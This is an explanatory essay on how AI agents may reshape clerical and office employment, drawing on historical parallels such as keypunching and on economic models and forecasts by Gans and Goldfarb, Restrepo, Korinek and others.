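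### Checking AI compared with keypunching and programming

Computers created keypunching and programming jobs in the 1950s. Keypunching shrank once machines could read documents, while programming kept growing. Jobs checking and supervising AI could either shrink or grow.

Most routine checking of AI work looks like keypunching, a new job that scanners later reduced, because clerks have less to do as the AI improves. Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks a day that each take a clerk ten minutes, or 167 hours of work. It gives them to an AI agent that succeeds 54 percent of the time. Clerks spend three minutes checking each result and redo the failures, which takes them about 127 hours in all. If the agent's success rate rises to 90 percent, they work 67 hours. If it reaches 99 percent and the office decides to check only one task in ten, checking takes five hours.

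Deciding what the agents should do and investigating why they failed looks more like a systems analyst's work. BNY already describes its operators as people who train agents. But a bank may not need many people to do this work, because one person can set rules for an agent that handles thousands of payments. In 1963, when insurers had used computers for almost a decade, analysts and programmers made up less than 1 percent of their office staff.

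*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI will drive the cost of doing measurable work toward zero. Clerical work is among the easiest to measure, which is why employers could count keystrokes. A supervisor's judgment about whether an agent treated a customer fairly is harder to measure and probably safer from automation.

The economy as a whole has added many new kinds of work. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to an MIT summary of research by Autor and three colleagues.

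The rate at which new tasks replace automated ones may have slowed. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept up with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but replaced only about half of them from 1987 to 2017. Clerical jobs therefore grew alongside computers in years that were unusually good for new work in general. In their three scenarios for AI, Korinek and colleagues assume that new tasks replace half, a quarter or none of the automated ones.

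New jobs also tend to go to different people. The MIT Stone Center research found that younger and more educated workers hold a disproportionate share of them, even within the same occupation and industry. Keypunching was an exception, since women with ordinary schooling could move into it after a short course. AI offers no obvious equivalent for the office as a whole, because agents use the records as they are.

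### Women in the affected jobs

Women held most routine office jobs in the 1950s because employers gave them those jobs and seldom considered them for better ones. The rules that produced this pattern are gone, but women are still concentrated in clerical work. Most of the workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider highly exposed to AI and least able to adapt are women, so the burden of AI in offices is likely to fall mainly on women again.

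The ways companies and workers can adjust have changed more. Bank of America could expect most of its bookkeepers to leave within a few years. A clerk today is more likely to be in her 40s or 50s and to need the job until she retires, so companies can't count on her leaving. She would also find it harder to start again than a 20-year-old would.

Women also have a better chance of getting the new jobs than they did in the 1960s. Employers can't legally reserve them for men, and many more women have degrees. But these changes help women in general more than they help the clerks who lose their jobs, few of whom could move straight into designing AI systems.

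Care work is a more likely destination. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, wages rise fastest in occupations that AI can't do directly, such as health aides and personal care. In the middle scenario, pay in these occupations is 5.9 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and in the extreme scenario it is 33.6 percent higher. Unemployed sales and office workers already move into these occupations 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for unemployed managers and professionals.

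The wage gains in the model probably overstate how well someone who has to switch occupations would do. Workers in the model earn the going rate in a new occupation as soon as they enter it, with no wage penalty for lost experience. Displaced telephone operators often did face such a penalty. A clerk who moved to a care home after 20 years in claims would have a lot of knowledge that the new employer has no reason to pay for.

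### Economists who expect people to keep essential tasks

The main theoretical dispute is about what happens to the tasks that machines can't yet do. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Avi Goldfarb argue in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that these tasks can become more valuable. The paper builds on a model by Michael Kremer in which a product is only as good as its weakest parts.

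Suppose a claims clerk spends four hours a day gathering documents and four dealing with claimants. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of her day is the two qualities multiplied together, 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine gathers the documents as well as she did and she spends all eight hours on claimants, the value rises to 4 × 8 = 32. If the machine is only half as good as she was at gathering documents, the value stays at 2 × 8 = 16.

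An index that adds up exposed tasks would put half of this job at risk, yet the clerk is now twice as productive and the work still can't be done without her. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indexes overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, and that workers' income can rise while automation is only partial.

The example works only if extra time with a claimant keeps improving the result. That's plausible for a disputed injury claim, but spending twice as long on a change of address adds little. The employer must also want twice the value, rather than the same value with half the staff. Gans himself writes that displacement may be more direct in clerical work than in law or medicine.

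In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor contrasted taxi drivers with proofreaders. Ride-hailing apps made it easier to become a driver, so the number of drivers rose by 249 percent between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated. Proofreaders lost their simpler tasks, and their wages rose as their numbers fell. Both jobs were exposed to automation, so exposure alone would not have predicted either outcome.

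### Economists who expect machines to do nearly everything

In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek questions whether the last two centuries are a guide at all. For most of history, land was scarce and people were plentiful, so wages were low. The Industrial Revolution made labor the scarce input, and wages rose. If AI lets companies reproduce labor, labor could stop being scarce.

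In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation and investment. If machines take over tasks slowly enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. This result depends on people always having more complex tasks to move on to, so it fails if there is a limit to how complex a task humans can do and machines reach it.

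In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen if AI could do all work, given enough computing power. He divides work into bottlenecks, which an economy needs more of as it grows, and supplementary work, which it could keep at a fixed level without much harm. Energy supply and logistics are possible bottlenecks, and customer support is one of his examples of supplementary work.

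Restrepo explains why people wouldn't keep any bottleneck tasks to themselves, as they might if people and computers specialized the way trading countries do. The number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing, so a bottleneck task that only people did would hold back everything else. Eventually it would be worth using computers for that task too.

When all work is a bottleneck, his equation for the economy's output is simple:

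*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

Here *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and *A* is the value of a unit of computing power. Each worker earns *Ac*, the value of the computing power she saves. If *cH* is 10 and *Q* is 90, workers receive 10 percent of all income. If *Q* grows to 990, they receive 1 percent, though each worker's wage is unchanged.

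If AI could do everything, wages wouldn't fall to zero, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before. But the cost of the machine would limit what any particular worker could earn. In April 2026, Anthropic's best model cost $1.80 per task in Zapier's test. If a clerk does six such tasks an hour, an agent that made no mistakes would do her hour's work for $10.80, and an employer would have little reason to pay her more than that. Clerks could still have jobs. Restrepo notes that people would keep some supplementary work, because so many would be available to do it that automating it wouldn't be worth the computing power.

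Gans and Goldfarb show that the last human tasks become more valuable as machines take over the others. In Restrepo's model, that rising value makes those tasks worth automating. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long people will keep the last tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, suggest it could be a long time. In their model, even an economy on its way to full automation gets there slowly, because the share of tasks that people do falls according to a power law. In the simplest version, a share of 20 percent after ten years would still be 10 percent after 20. Long-run wages in their model stagnate in the meantime.

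The length of that interval matters more to clerks than where it ends. Proof machine operators kept their bottleneck for decades, but keypunch operators began to lose theirs within about ten years. Clerks also have weaker bottlenecks than lawyers or doctors, because a company can more easily separate their tasks and because extra care adds less value to their work. So even if Gans and Goldfarb are right about most jobs for the next decade, their argument may apply least to clerical work.

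### Forecasts for clerks and other office workers

Current forecasts differ enormously, partly because they cover different groups.

| Source | Group | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 6% fewer jobs from 2024 to 2034 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | Managers, professionals, sales and office workers | 0.5% fewer jobs by 2030 |
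| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change | Same | 3.9% fewer |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | Same | 21.5% fewer |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Up to half gone in one to five years |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Most white-collar tasks | Fully automated in 12 to 18 months |

Garicano, who reports the first forecast and the last two, thinks Amodei is wrong to assume that jobs disappear when their tasks are automated. He expects no mass unemployment in rich countries that can pay for the transition. But much of the surviving work he describes is in management, accountable professional jobs and personal services, so clerks could still lose their jobs even if he is right about the economy. Employment of travel agents, for example, is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000, while the earnings of those who remain have risen from 87 to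 99 percent of the private-sector average.

Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to their scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and the median answers led to a result close to the middle scenario. About 53 percent of respondents thought AI could already write routine business emails and documents as well as a skilled professional, and 75 percent expected it to do so by 2030.

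Their figures for office work may be too low. The group they model includes nearly two-thirds of American workers, from nurses to engineers, and clerks are more exposed to AI than most of them. Their starting estimate of AI's abilities also uses data from late 2025, before agents made most of their recent progress on office tasks. But companies may adopt AI more slowly than even the modest scenario assumes, just as insurers were slow to move their master files to computers. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still have jobs in 2030 that are not fundamentally different from today's, but much less sure about 2040.

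The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast for bookkeeping clerks looks the least likely to hold. The bureau expects their numbers to fall by 0.6 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent a year between 1980 and 2018. For the forecast to be right, AI, the most capable office technology so far, would have to reduce their numbers more slowly than spreadsheets and accounting software did.
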